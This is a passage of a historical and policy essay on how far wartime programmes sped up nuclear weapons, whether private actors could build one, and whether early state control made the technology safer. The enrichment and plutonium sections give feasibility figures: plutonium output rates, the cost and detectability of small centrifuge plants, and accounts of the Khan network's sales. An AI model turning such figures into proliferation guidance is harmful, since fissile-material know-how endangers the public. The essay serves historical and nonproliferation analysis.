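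Yglesias admits that his account is speculative. It also departs far from Levy's minimal rewrite, since removing the war changes where the physicists lived and what governments could spend. The order of events he proposes is also doubtful. The Paris team applied for its patent on explosive charges in the same week as its reactor patents, and any reactor that runs on natural uranium makes plutonium. Peacetime governments might have been slow to pay for a bomb, but they would have read about the possibility in the same journals as the engineers and would not have needed to wait for a mature power industry.

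### How much depended on single decisions

If the date of the bomb depended on one letter or one meeting, a small change could have moved it a long way. Einstein's 1939 letter to Roosevelt is the most famous candidate, but Wellerstein (2014), in *A bomb without Einstein?*, concludes that removing Einstein from history would have changed very little. Roosevelt had heard about fission before the letter reached him. By early 1941, the uranium committee he set up in response had failed to convince the officials who ran American science that a bomb was worth building, so the Manhattan Project may not have needed the committee. Einstein's physics was not essential either, because physicists can calculate the energy of fission from the electrical repulsion between the two fragments of the nucleus, without using E = mc².

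The discovery of fission did not depend on one team either. Wellerstein quotes Ernest Lawrence, who wrote after the war that his Berkeley laboratory would have found fission within a few weeks if the Germans had not published it.

Wellerstein argues that the British report of 1941 pushed the United States towards building a bomb when its own committee had not, and that without the report the country would probably not have had one ready by the summer of 1945. The scientific discoveries would probably have come at about the same time anyway, because several groups were doing the same experiments. The timing of the large commitment seems to have been less secure, since it depended on one group of physicists getting a calculation roughly right and on a few officials paying attention to it.

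The hydrogen bomb is a second case. It uses a fission bomb to set off nuclear fusion, which can release far more energy. President Harry Truman ordered work on it in January 1950, the United States tested a full-scale device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested its own in November 1955. The physicist Herbert York later considered what would have happened without Truman's order. He thought the United States would most probably have waited until August 1953, when the Soviet Union tested a large bomb that used some fusion, and would then have hurried to a full-scale test in 1955 or 1956. He expected that the Soviet weapon would also have come later, because the American test of 1952 had shown Soviet scientists that such a weapon could work. In his worst case, the Soviet Union would have kept to its actual schedule and the two countries would have finished at about the same time.

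On York's estimate, Truman's decision therefore brought the American date forward by three or four years, and a Soviet test would soon have forced him or his successor to make the same decision. York may have been too confident, because the design that made the weapon practical dates from March 1951, after the crash programme had begun, and its inventors might not have found it as soon without the programme.

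When the United States decided to pursue the hydrogen bomb in 1950, it already had the laboratories, reactors and trained staff, and it had a rival close behind. In 1941 no country had the plants needed to make an atomic bomb, and the record of the five wartime programmes shows that no other government was close to building them. Without the American commitment of 1942, the atomic bomb would therefore probably have been delayed by more than the three or four years that York found for the hydrogen bomb.

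### Why the United States hurried

The scientists who pressed for an American bomb were afraid of a German one. German chemists had discovered fission, and Germany still had Werner Heisenberg, a founder of quantum mechanics. Even a short Nazi monopoly on the bomb might have decided the war. Without that fear, the programme would have been hard to justify. As Yglesias points out, American strategy was to defeat Germany first, so officials would have turned down a very expensive project that was of no use against Germany.

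Belfield (2022), in *Are you really in a race?*, argues that the fear of a German bomb was mistaken. In June 1942 the German leadership decided against a large atomic programme. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the physicists advising him expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and other weapons needed the materials and labour. The United States fully committed to building a bomb three months later, in September 1942. Belfield concludes that the main effect was to bring nuclear weapons forward, perhaps by a decade, since the United States might never have spent so heavily on a bomb in peacetime. He adds that the Soviet Union caught up within four years only because its spies had learned so much from the Manhattan Project.

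In *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026) assess how close Germany could have come to a bomb if it had tried, by applying the real costs, staffing and timetable of the Manhattan Project to German conditions. They use Germany's V-2 rocket as a guide to the largest project the country could support. The V-2 cost about 2 billion marks, while the German uranium project cost about 10 million, or 0.5% of that.

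A uranium bomb was out of Germany's reach. By the end of the war, the enrichment plants at Oak Ridge were using close to 1 percent of American electricity, an amount equal to about 3 percent of Germany's. Similar plants in Germany would also have been easy targets for bombers. German scientists gave up one enrichment method in the autumn of 1941 because it worked badly on uranium gas, and their centrifuges never got beyond the experimental stage.

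Plutonium was a little more promising. Popp and colleagues think Germany could conceivably have built a few plutonium bombs if it had launched an aggressive programme by about the middle of 1940 and everything had gone well. American physicists published the evidence that reactors would make plutonium in June 1940. The Allies landed in Normandy in June 1944, so Germany had four years, but it lacked almost everything it needed. Before anyone has a reactor, only a cyclotron (a type of particle accelerator) can make enough plutonium to study. In 1939 nine of the world's fourteen working cyclotrons were in the United States, and Germany did not get a substantial one running until shortly before the end of the war. German industry produced about 13.7 tonnes of uranium metal in the whole war, while a single American pilot reactor held 100 tonnes.

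Most importantly, nobody in Germany made a calculation like the one Frisch and Peierls had made in a few days in Birmingham. When the German army reviewed its uranium research in February 1942, its long report mentioned other scientists' plutonium work in an appendix but contained none of the army's own. Popp and colleagues therefore say that Germany never began a bomb programme, rather than that it began one and failed. They also argue that German graphite was too impure, so the measurement that ruled it out was sound and heavy water was the right choice. Ord and others treat that measurement as a mistake.

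The historian Mark Walker reads the same records differently. He holds that the scientists worked as hard as they could with what they had, and that whether they tried to build a bomb depends on the meaning of "try". But he agrees that the Nazi state never made the industrial effort, which is what determines whether the United States was in a race. The German evidence thus supports Belfield's argument and goes further, since there was no German bomb programme to stop in 1942. Fear of a German bomb in 1939 or 1940 was not foolish, because one was still just possible then and the people who feared it could not see inside the German programme.

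Some of them did have clues. German physicists kept publishing through the war, producing some 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays, and a government running a crash programme was unlikely to have left its best physicists time to write them. Peierls read the German journals for British intelligence in the early years of the war and found the results reassuring. In August 1942 he and Klaus Fuchs, another physicist in the British programme, surveyed the recent papers again and were not much alarmed. But this evidence was not conclusive. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, studied a revealing German paper in March 1944 and warned that the ignorance it displayed might be a deliberate deception.

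One reader of Belfield's essay objected that the argument relied on hindsight, and Belfield agreed that the scientists were arguably right to hurry given what they knew. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022) argues more carefully that the scientists were right to press for the bomb in 1942, but that better intelligence could have delayed it. This seems correct. A Nazi monopoly would have been so terrible that even a small chance of one could justify hurrying, but not if good evidence showed that the chance was close to zero.

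But the timing of intelligence about Germany mattered as much as its accuracy. Reliable news might have stopped or slowed the American programme in 1942, before construction began. By late 1944, when the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned that there was no German bomb to deter and left Los Alamos, the United States had spent most of the money and was still fighting Japan. The news changed almost nothing, and Rotblat was the only scientist who resigned because of it.

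### An estimate

A different British report is probably the smallest change that would have prevented the crash programme. Suppose the MAUD Committee had concluded in 1941 that a bomb would need tons of uranium-235, as physicists had once assumed. The war goes on as before, and a few universities keep their research contracts, but no government spends heavily on fission until the war is over. This removes nearly all the serious work, because Germany never started and Soviet scientists learned much of what they knew from British and American secrets. The ranges below are judgements, and each depends on the one before it.

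Fermi's team started the first reactor in Chicago in December 1942. The physics was ready early, and the hard part was getting enough pure material. According to Popp and colleagues, the team had more than 350 tonnes of graphite, 5.6 tonnes of uranium metal and 36 tonnes of uranium oxide available for the reactor. Fermi's last experiment at Columbia, early that year, had used only 3.9 tonnes of oxide. Government money bought about nine times as much oxide within a year, and a small research contract could have bought that much only slowly.

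The heavy-water route the Paris team had chosen was slower still. The first American heavy-water reactor, which started in 1944, used about 6.3 tonnes of heavy water. The Norwegian plant would have needed more than fifty years to make that much at its original rate of 10 kilograms a month, and about three years at the improved process's 180 kilograms a month. The 167 litres that Allier brought to France were about 3 percent of what the American reactor used. Blackett therefore seems too confident that the Paris team would have built the first reactor, unless the team had switched to graphite or waited for Norway to expand.

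Without the wartime programmes, the date of the first reactor would have depended most on the supply of pure graphite and uranium. If wartime officials had let a university or a company buy large amounts of both, a reactor might have run in 1943 or 1944. If they had refused, it would have had to wait until after the war, with 1948 as a reasonable outer limit.

**The first state bomb.** Past programmes give some idea of how long a country with a reactor takes to build a bomb. The United States and the Soviet Union each tested their first bomb less than three years after starting their first reactor, while Britain took about five years and France about eleven. The three later countries already knew that a bomb would work, and the Soviet Union had stolen much of the design, so a country going first without a war might well have been slower than the United States.

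On the assumption above, no government commits to building a bomb before the end of 1945. If one had then started at once and moved at nearly the American speed, it could have tested a bomb in 1949. If the first reactor had come only in 1948 and the government had then moved at the French pace, the test would have come in 1959. American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union would need a decade from the end of the war, until about 1955, which falls between these dates, but the real Soviet programme took four years.

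The early or mid-1950s seem most likely, partly because the bomb would have become cheaper. A government that already had a working reactor would have known that plutonium was practical and could have skipped the enrichment plants. Hanford and Los Alamos together cost about $440 million. Spread over five years, that is about $88 million a year, roughly a tenth of what the United States spent on the bomb in 1944. This weakens Belfield's point that wartime levels of spending would have been hard to justify in peacetime, because a peacetime programme could have spent much less each year.

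The date depends most on whether rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union would have led one of them to commit to a bomb programme in the late 1940s. The MAUD Committee argued that no country would want to be without such a weapon, which suggests that it would have. But nobody would have seen a bomb explode, and officials with falling budgets are slow to pay for something that may not work.

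A company could have got the plutonium for a bomb from a commercial power reactor, though it would also have needed a separation plant. It would not have needed a large industry behind it, because a 100-megawatt reactor makes enough plutonium for a Nagasaki-type bomb in about 80 days. With military money, it took 14 years to get from the Chicago reactor to Calder Hall. If private reactors had developed as quickly from a start between 1943 and 1948, companies could have obtained the plutonium by about 1960. If they had needed the thirty years that nuclear power took to become competitive, plus a few more because they had no naval funding, the date would have been closer to 1985.

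A company could have built a bomb by those dates, but it may never have wanted to, because a bomb would still have had no lawful market. A private actor could have built one first only if every government had ignored the weapon for a decade or more after the first reactor, which is possible but unlikely. In that case, the date would have depended mostly on whether governments let companies keep the plutonium their reactors made.

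| Device | Real date | Date without the wartime programmes | Acceleration | Assumption that moves the date most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reactor | December 1942 | 1943 to 1948 | 1 to 6 years | Whether researchers could buy enough pure graphite and uranium during the war |
| First state bomb | July 1945 | 1949 to 1959 | 4 to 14 years | Whether some government committed itself in the late 1940s |
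| First private bomb | None known | Not before 1960 to 1985, and perhaps never | No figure possible | Whether companies could keep the plutonium from their reactors |

Belfield's figure of a decade is towards the upper end of the range for the state bomb. There is no figure for a private bomb because, as far as anyone knows, no company or armed group has built a nuclear weapon, so there is no real date to compare with.

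The Manhattan Project brought the American government's bomb forward by several years, but it may have brought a private one forward by much less, or even delayed it. The project showed everyone that a bomb was possible, trained thousands of scientists and engineers, and led to reactors that companies later ran, all of which should have brought a private bomb closer. But it also gave the government the patents, the plants and most of the secrets, and in 1946 Congress put both civilian and military nuclear technology under one federal agency.

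## Has any private actor been able to build a nuclear weapon since 1945?

Nobody has found evidence that any private actor has ever built a nuclear weapon, so the lead of states over private actors is more than 81 years and still growing. A private group might in theory have built a bomb and hidden it, but it would have gained little from a weapon it never tested, used or threatened to use.

Private actors may have lacked the knowledge to design a bomb, the fissile material to make one, or the organisation to run the project. They may also have barely tried, because they had no lawful buyer.

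### Designing a bomb from published sources

In 1964 Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, hired two young physicists with no weapons experience, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear bomb from public sources. The project was called the Nth Country Experiment, after the unknown country that might be next to get the bomb. National Security Archive (2025) has published the surviving records. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. The bomb had to be powerful enough to matter militarily, and a small country had to be able to build it in small numbers. The physicists could use the laboratory's computers but none of its secrets. They had to communicate with the supervising committee in writing so that its members' reactions wouldn't reveal any answers.

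The physicists chose the more difficult of the two types of bomb used in 1945, partly because it was the more interesting problem. They finished the design after about three person-years of work, and the laboratory held a "hypothetical test" of it in April 1967. The physicists believed their bomb would work even though the design had never had a real test.

Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, doubts that the experiment shows that designing a bomb is easy. Censors removed most of the report, including the passages on whether the design would have worked. In what remains, two Livermore reviewers wrote that the laboratory's calculations differed from the physicists' figures, and that confidence in the expected yield seemed unwarranted. The main evidence of success Wellerstein could find came from Dobson, one of the physicists, who recalled decades later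 that a senior colleague had told him the bomb would have made an explosion "on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima".

Records released since then make it somewhat more likely that the experiment succeeded. A State Department official who heard the physicists' briefing wrote at the time that they had achieved a workable design. James Frank, the Livermore weapons designer who edited the report, also told officials that the experiment had succeeded. Neither statement indicates how large the explosion would have been, and the State Department official may only have repeated what the briefers told him.

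Even if the design was good, Frank suggested that not just any three physicists could have produced it, because the laboratory selected its researchers strictly and these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. He also thought that stolen blueprints would convey some basic facts but not the understanding needed to use them. Wellerstein similarly argues that American and Soviet designers trusted their weapons because they had data from thousands of test explosions, which a newcomer would not have. A terrorist group might care less about such confidence than a government would, since an explosion much weaker than the experiment required could still kill a great many people.

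The experiment also covered only the design. An appendix to the report estimated that a country would need several hundred staff, plus a reactor and processing plants costing about $60 million to build and about $10 million a year to run, with plutonium production as the main expense. By the 1960s, published science had therefore made a bomb much easier to design, but it had not supplied the fissile material needed to build one.

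### How enrichment became cheap

The Manhattan Project gave up on the centrifuge, which later made enrichment cheap. *Zippe's Centrifuges* (Wellerstein, 2012) summarises research on this by R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear security specialist. The project left the work to a single laboratory, run by Jesse Beams at the University of Virginia, and in 1941 gave the centrifuge nearly four times as much money as gaseous diffusion. Beams could not make the machines reliable, and the project dropped them in 1944. In the early 1950s Gernot Zippe, an Austrian prisoner of war in the Soviet Union, and his colleagues solved the mechanical problems with a few simple changes and no special materials. Kemp concludes that wartime engineers could have built a working centrifuge if they had developed the design further.

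The Soviet Union released Zippe in 1956, and he then promoted centrifuges in Europe and the United States as a commercial product. American officials tried to make the technology secret in 1960, but foreigners working abroad had made the main advances, so the rules applied only to people in the United States.

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that nearly every state could now build basic centrifuges without foreign help. Milan (2025), in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, quotes Kemp's comparison of a small centrifuge plant with the wartime gaseous diffusion plant, which employed some 12,000 people at its peak and covered 44 acres. By the 1960s, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that fit in a school cafeteria, ran on one diesel generator and enriched enough uranium for one bomb a year. Kemp thought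 such a plant might cost as little as $20 million in 2014. The wartime plant cost about $8 billion in 2016 prices, some 400 times as much. That ratio exaggerates the saving because the wartime plant had a much larger capacity, but the smallest useful plant has clearly become far cheaper.

A uranium enrichment plant has also become far harder to find. Wood, Glaser and Kemp calculate in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (2008) that a centrifuge plant uses about 160 watts per square metre, roughly as much as a catering business, while a gaseous diffusion plant uses about 10,000. A centrifuge plant can look like any other industrial building, and it leaks so little gas that inspectors could not detect the leak from more than a few kilometres away. Union Carbide's nuclear division had already warned that a small secret centrifuge plant would not be too difficult to build,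 in a report that was more than fifty years old when the National Security Archive (2012) published it.

Obtaining fissile material is less of an obstacle than it was in 1945, because enriching uranium no longer requires a large or conspicuous site. Making plutonium still requires a reactor, which is much harder to hide. Wood and colleagues nevertheless call producing fissile material the most difficult step in building a weapon.

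Kemp's evidence is about states. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports his finding that 14 countries acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. Even a poor government can train engineers openly, import equipment under its own name and decide who may enter the site. A private group has to hide from its host government as well as from foreign intelligence agencies. The $20 million also does not cover uranium, a way to turn it into gas and back into metal, or people able to make the weapon itself.

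### Why later bomb projects did worse

Hymans (2013), in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, found that bomb projects became slower and less successful even though the technology became easier. He counted seventeen dedicated projects since the start of the nuclear age, meaning those in which a country's top leaders had clearly committed to producing a bomb.

| Start of project | Projects | Successes by 2013 | Average time to success |
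|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1970 | 7 | 7 | About 7 years |
| 1970 or later | 10 | 3 | About 17 years |

Hymans blames the failures on management. The early projects mostly let scientists and engineers control their own work, even in the Soviet Union. In many later ones, a single ruler could overrule the experts, promote favourites and demand impossible results. Iraq spent about a billion dollars in the 1980s and produced only tiny quantities of enriched uranium. China, which was much poorer, tested a bomb in 1964 after nine years, because the general in charge, Nie Rongzhen, protected his experts from Maoist politics. Lack of money does not explain the failures, because the countries that failed were on average richer per person when they started than the countries that succeeded. Hymans also doubts that inspections and export controls were the main cause, since they were weak until the early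 1990s and the slowdown began in the 1970s.

Seventeen cases is a small sample, and it is easy to call a project badly managed once it has failed. Kemp also accepts that management matters, but he thinks it stops fewer countries. In MIT News' *3 Questions* he names only Libya, and possibly Iraq, as states held back by their own institutions. He and Hymans disagree partly about which countries to count. Kemp studied centrifuge programmes, including those of Italy and Sweden, which never went on to build weapons. Hymans studied governments that had decided to build a bomb, and since 1970 few well-run countries have made that decision. So it may be true both that most countries could build a bomb and that most of those still trying manage their projects badly.

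Hymans argues that if many states still find the bomb so difficult, claims that stateless groups could easily make one deserve great scepticism. An armed group usually has a powerful leader, little tolerance for dissent and few scientists, all conditions he associates with failure. It would also have to keep its specialists loyal and hidden for years, perhaps longer than the seventeen years that the later successful states needed. Money alone has not been enough. Iraq failed after spending ten times the hundred million dollars that George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, wrote could make anyone a nuclear power. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that made nerve gas in the 1990s, also had plenty of money but did not build a bomb.

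The finding is weaker evidence that a company would fail to build a bomb. A good engineering firm gives its experts the independence that Hymans thinks a bomb project needs, and many firms are better managed than the Iraqi programme was. If companies have not built bombs, poor organisation is unlikely to be the reason.

### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, came closer than anyone else to running a private business in nuclear weapons technology. In the 1970s he worked in the Netherlands for Urenco, a British, Dutch and German enrichment consortium, and copied its centrifuge designs. He took them to Pakistan and used his European contacts to build the plant that enriched uranium for the country's first bomb. The Pakistani government wanted and paid for that work, so it was part of a state programme, although the technology came from a commercial one.

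According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Khan and his suppliers then marketed centrifuge designs, centrifuges, whole enrichment plants and a design for a nuclear weapon. Iran received its first blueprints and components in 1987. Libya bought a complete kit for an industrial-scale enrichment plant in 1997, and also received a weapon design. North Korea was another customer. Iraq turned Khan down because it suspected a trap.

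It is still unclear how much of this trade was private. Khan confessed on television in 2004 and, the Arms Control Association reports, denied that any government official had ever authorised him. His confession is poor evidence because it suited Pakistan's government, and President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, also concluded that the government did not direct the network, which it called "essentially a criminal operation", according to the newspaper Dawn. But the institute added that investigators had not established what Pakistani officials knew or did.

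The extent to which Khan's nuclear sales were private business probably differs from customer to customer. Tertrais (2008), in *Khan's Nuclear Exports*, thinks that Pakistan's military ruler, General Zia-ul-Haq, probably approved limited cooperation with Iran from 1986. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nonproliferation*, the physicist Robert Nelson describes the North Korean deal as an exchange of nuclear technology for ballistic missile technology, and missiles are of more use to a government than to a smuggler. The Libyan sales look most like private business. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig argues, as summarised in Strategic Studies Quarterly, that states share sensitive nuclear technology mainly for strategic reasons, because such deals bring in little profit. The North Korean exchange fits that pattern, but the analyst David Albright observed at the Carnegie Endowment (2010)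 that Khan's associates were largely motivated by money. Albright added that most of the companies that supplied parts did not know what the parts were for.

Khan's business was therefore at least partly private, but he sold technology that states and a state-backed consortium had already developed, and his known customers were governments. The goods were also not enough on their own to produce a bomb. Hymans reports that when inspectors came to remove Libya's equipment after it gave up its programme in 2003, they found much of it still in its packing crates. The network is good evidence that private actors can spread nuclear technology, but weak evidence that they could have developed it or turned it into a weapon.

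### Companies that enrich uranium

Some companies can already do the hardest part of a bomb programme, which is enriching uranium. Industrial partners from Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany founded Urenco in 1971, following a 1970 treaty between the three countries. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology*, it was then the only centrifuge programme outside the established nuclear powers that existed solely to make low-enriched uranium for sale. The British and Dutch governments each own a third of Urenco, so it is not wholly private.

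New American companies want to join the market. Centrus runs centrifuges in Ohio. General Matter, a start-up, plans a plant at Paducah, Kentucky. Global Laser Enrichment uses lasers that can be tuned to act on only one isotope of uranium. It received a licence in 2012 for a plant in North Carolina that it never built, and in 2025 it applied for a licence for a plant at Paducah. The US government no longer runs the industry but is a major source of its funding. In January 2026 the Department of Energy awarded $900 million each to Centrus, General Matter and the American arm of Orano, a French state-owned company.

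In the United States, a company needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to enrich uranium commercially. The licence limits how far the company may enrich the uranium, and the company must account for its material, guard the site and protect secret technology. These conditions matter because enrichment can produce both reactor fuel and weapons material. Wood and colleagues estimate that a centrifuge plant sized to supply one commercial reactor could produce enough highly enriched uranium for dozens of weapons a year, and that its operator could convert the plant to weapons production before other governments had time to respond.

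A commercial enrichment company would still have to design and build the weapon, but it already has the engineers, the uranium and a site where centrifuges would not arouse suspicion. It has no permission to build a weapon and no customer for one, and regulators know where its plant is. For companies like these, the long lag behind governments is probably due more to law and lack of demand than to inability.

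### Could terrorists get a bomb?

Among private actors with no lawful buyer for a bomb, terrorists are the most likely to want one. The political scientist Graham Allison warned in *Nuclear Terrorism* (2004) that, on current trends, a nuclear attack on the United States within ten years was more likely than not. He worried most that a group would steal or buy fissile material and so avoid having to produce it, which has been the most expensive step for states. No such attack happened, but this is only weak evidence against his estimate, because "more likely than not" can mean a probability as low as 51 percent.

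John Mueller, another political scientist, replied in *Atomic Obsession* (2010) that a group would have to get past about twenty separate obstacles, from finding a corrupt insider to setting off the finished weapon. If it had an even chance at each, its chance of passing all of them would be

(1/2)²⁰ ≈ 1 in 1,000,000

The arithmetic is correct, but each probability should assume that the earlier steps succeeded. A group that has stolen enough uranium and smuggled it across a border is probably well organised and well funded, so its chances at the next step may be much better than even. If they were 80 percent at every step, the overall chance of success would be about 1 in 90. Mueller's figure also applies to a single attempt, and several groups might try. His list is more useful for showing how many things have to go right than for estimating the odds.

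Michael Levi's *On Nuclear Terrorism* (2007) argues that guards, border checks and police work do not each have to be perfect, because a plot can fail at any stage and a group that fears failure may choose another weapon. RUSI likewise judges in *The nuclear black market* that terrorists are more likely to seek chemical or biological weapons or ordinary explosives, because a nuclear weapon takes so much knowledge. Hymans goes further and calls the idea of terrorists building a bomb by themselves "a fantasy". Selden, who had helped to design one from published sources, thought a group with great technical skill and a lot of resources could do it. Hymans's greater knowledge of failed projects seems more relevant to a group starting without nuclear material than Selden's greater knowledge of design, but stolen material would make Selden's view more plausible.

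A group could avoid nearly all this work if a government gave it a finished bomb. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue in *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* (2013) that a government that did this could not expect to stay anonymous. They found that investigators identified the group responsible for 97 percent of the attacks that killed ten or more people in the United States or a major ally. Few terrorist groups have state sponsors, and those that do usually have only one, so identifying the group would soon lead investigators to the government that supplied the weapon. These attacks were conventional, but investigators would presumably try at least as hard after a nuclear one.

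Lieber and Press's argument is strongest for a deliberate decision by a government that expects to be punished. It is less reassuring about an insider who sells without permission, as Khan may have done in Libya. A group that obtained a finished bomb from such an insider would be the first private holder of a nuclear weapon, but it would not have developed one. If a group instead stole only the uranium and built the rest itself, it would be the first private actor to make a working device. That would end the lead time, even though a state had done the most expensive part of the work.

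## Did early government control make nuclear technology safer?

Governments took control of nuclear technology before companies had much use for it, which may be one reason why no private actor has built a bomb. The argument that early control made the world safer has three premises. The first is that a government that develops a dangerous technology before anyone else learns what the danger is before others face it. The second is that the government can take control of the bottleneck while nobody else needs it. The third is that it can write the rules before companies have made investments that the rules would put at risk. If these premises are true, the technology should be safer than if companies had developed it and governments had tried to regulate them afterwards.

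The United States had the only atomic bombs between 1945 and 1949, so its record in those years is the best test of how well a government uses such a lead.

### What the first government knew

Some scientists saw the danger before the bomb existed. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how the Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Winston Churchill and then Franklin Roosevelt in 1944 and urged them to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and negotiate, because he expected an arms race otherwise. In September 1944, Vannevar Bush and James Conant advised the secretary of war that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, about four years after the first American test. Few people outside the project could have made that forecast, because few of them knew the United States was developing a bomb.

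But the forecast had little influence on policy. General Groves decided who could see secret information, and he believed the American monopoly would last for many years. Bush, Conant and Szilard disagreed, but the secrecy rules kept them from arguing their case. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, President Truman's confidence in a long monopoly came directly from Groves. Military planners were also badly informed. Their war plan of January 1946 called for 196 atomic bombs, although the country had only about seven at the end of that year. Carl Robichaud, a nuclear policy specialist, wrote in the magazine Asterisk in 2023 that an American intelligence report of 1949 still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union tested one a few months after the report.

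Groves also misjudged which information was dangerous. He supported publishing Smyth's official account in August 1945, partly because he thought it would be of little use to the Soviet Union. The Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies. The first edition mentioned the unexpected effect that had shut down the Hanford reactor. Groves cut the passage from the second edition, and Soviet officials noticed when they compared the two editions.

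A company would also have kept secrets, but it could not have used the law to silence its critics. By developing nuclear technology first, the American government learned what the danger was, but wartime secrecy kept much of that knowledge from the officials who needed it.

### The attempt to corner uranium

In the earliest attempt to control a nuclear bottleneck, the United States and Britain bought up about 90 percent of the world's high-grade uranium ore during the war. Bush and Conant warned in 1944 that the United States could not monopolise raw materials for long. Groves disagreed because he thought the Soviet Union had only low-grade ore and would need a "revolution in extraction techniques" to use it quickly.

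A bomb programme needs little ore by mining-industry standards. Ord estimates that each American uranium bomb required about 10 tonnes of natural uranium, and that the whole American plutonium programme, which produced several bombs, required about 500 tonnes. A rival therefore needed only a few modest sources. The Soviet Union found one in defeated Germany, and the head of its programme said the captured uranium brought his first plutonium reactor forward by about a year.

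If capturing one stock of uranium saved the Soviet programme a year, a shortage of ore had been slowing it down. The purchases therefore probably delayed the programme, though by much less than Groves expected. They also made negotiating with the Soviet Union riskier, because talks about controlling uranium might have revealed the secret buying.

The plants that turned ore into fissile material were a more lasting bottleneck, and the American government already owned them.

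### The Atomic Energy Acts

Truman signed the *Atomic Energy Act* on 1 August 1946, less than a year after Hiroshima. It made all fissile material in the United States the property of the new Atomic Energy Commission, which had to compensate any previous owner. The commission also owned every plant that could make enough material for a bomb. Inventors could no longer patent anything useful only for making fissile material or weapons, but they could apply for a payment.

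The Act made nuclear information secret by default, whereas most secrecy laws require an official to classify a document first. It defined "restricted data" as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, or using that material to generate power. This data stayed secret until the commission decided that publishing it would do no harm.

Congress made civilian uses of nuclear technology subject to "the paramount objective of assuring the common defense and security". It also listed stronger competition between private companies among the law's aims, even though the law set up a government monopoly. Congress acknowledged that any such law would need revising as the technology changed. The notes in the U.S. Code (2009) show that it amended the section on the commission and its committees in five different years between 1947 and 1953.

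The premise that early rules meet less private resistance is fairly well supported here, since there was no nuclear power industry to lobby against the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The main dispute was over whether soldiers or civilians should be in charge, and conservatives generally wanted more military control than liberals did. Under the compromise, civilians ran the Atomic Energy Commission, but the Act required them to consult a committee from the War and Navy Departments on any matter the committee considered military. The House of Representatives passed its version by 265 votes to 79.

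If companies had built the plants with their own money, Congress would have had to buy or seize them. The government's long dispute over the plutonium patents suggests that this would have been possible but slow. State ownership was much easier because the government had built the plants first, even if that head start was not strictly necessary.

The secrecy rules were less successful. According to the online encyclopedia article *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, they prevented the United States from sharing restricted data even with Britain and Canada, which had contributed technology and staff to the wartime project. This caused a serious rift with Britain, which still tested its own bomb in October 1952.

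In 1954 Congress replaced the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 with one that let companies own and run reactors under licence. The government kept ownership of the fuel and leased it to them. In 1957 Congress limited how much companies would have to pay after an accident, and in 1964 it let them own fissile material, also under licence. Companies therefore entered the industry gradually, when the Atomic Energy Commission already had staff who knew how to account for the material. This is probably the best evidence for early control, although it was not a severe test, because the companies only wanted to sell electricity.

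The Atomic Energy Commission had to promote nuclear power as well as regulate it, a conflict of interest that lasted until Congress split the agency in 1974. A government that writes the rules before companies have money at stake may still write them to suit its own programme.

Early rules do not ensure that anyone will notice when the bottleneck changes. Acton recalls in *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology* that few people, even in the nuclear industry, paid much attention when General Electric acquired the rights to a laser enrichment method called Silex in 2006. Laser methods had seemed commercially hopeless, and in 1999 the United States Enrichment Corporation, a private company that the government had created, had abandoned an American one. By then, companies were deciding which enrichment methods were worth developing.

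### The Baruch Plan

American law could not control what other governments did. In January 1946 the secretary of state, James Byrnes, asked a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal to study international control, and the committee turned to consultants including Oppenheimer. Their report, finished in March, assumed that inspections would not be enough if each country kept its own dangerous plants. It proposed that an international authority own all uranium mines, refineries and plants with military uses.

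Countries could still run power stations on "denatured" fuel from the authority. The consultants wrongly believed this fuel would be useless for bombs. The authority would spread its plants across several countries so that no country could seize them all if the system broke down. The United States would hand over its bombs, materials and plants in stages.

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan at the United Nations, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch changed the plan to remove the Security Council veto in atomic matters and to punish violators quickly, possibly with an atomic attack. His version also returned mining and refining to private companies, perhaps to protect their independence. So private interests probably influenced the plan even though there was no nuclear power industry yet.

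Baruch's plan began with a survey of Soviet uranium. The Soviet Union would have had to reveal its resources before the United States gave up anything comparable, and the United States could then have withdrawn. The Soviet counterproposal was just as one-sided. It would have required the United States to destroy its bombs within three months, but would have let each country set its own penalties for violations and kept the veto. In December 1946 ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in practice blocked it.

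Zaidi and Dafoe call the plan's failure "overdetermined", meaning that the plan would probably have failed even without some of the causes. Any inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would have shown it where to attack the Soviet programme. Stalin had committed himself to a bomb in August 1945, and Andrei Gromyko, his delegate at the talks, wrote forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Many American officials also wanted to keep the bomb, since their army was too small to defend Europe without it. They expected to stay ahead for years, so they felt little urgency to reach an agreement.

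The American lead gave the United States something to offer, but it also made agreement harder. With only one side armed, any sequence of steps would have left one side exposed. Zaidi and Dafoe list several changes that might have made agreement possible, including Stalin's early death, less conflict over Europe and Asia, and equal nuclear and conventional strength between the two countries, which is the opposite of an early lead.

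They warn that this is a single case and that they know more about American decisions than Soviet ones. Even so, the episode suggests that a lead which helps a government control its own companies can make agreement with a rival government harder.

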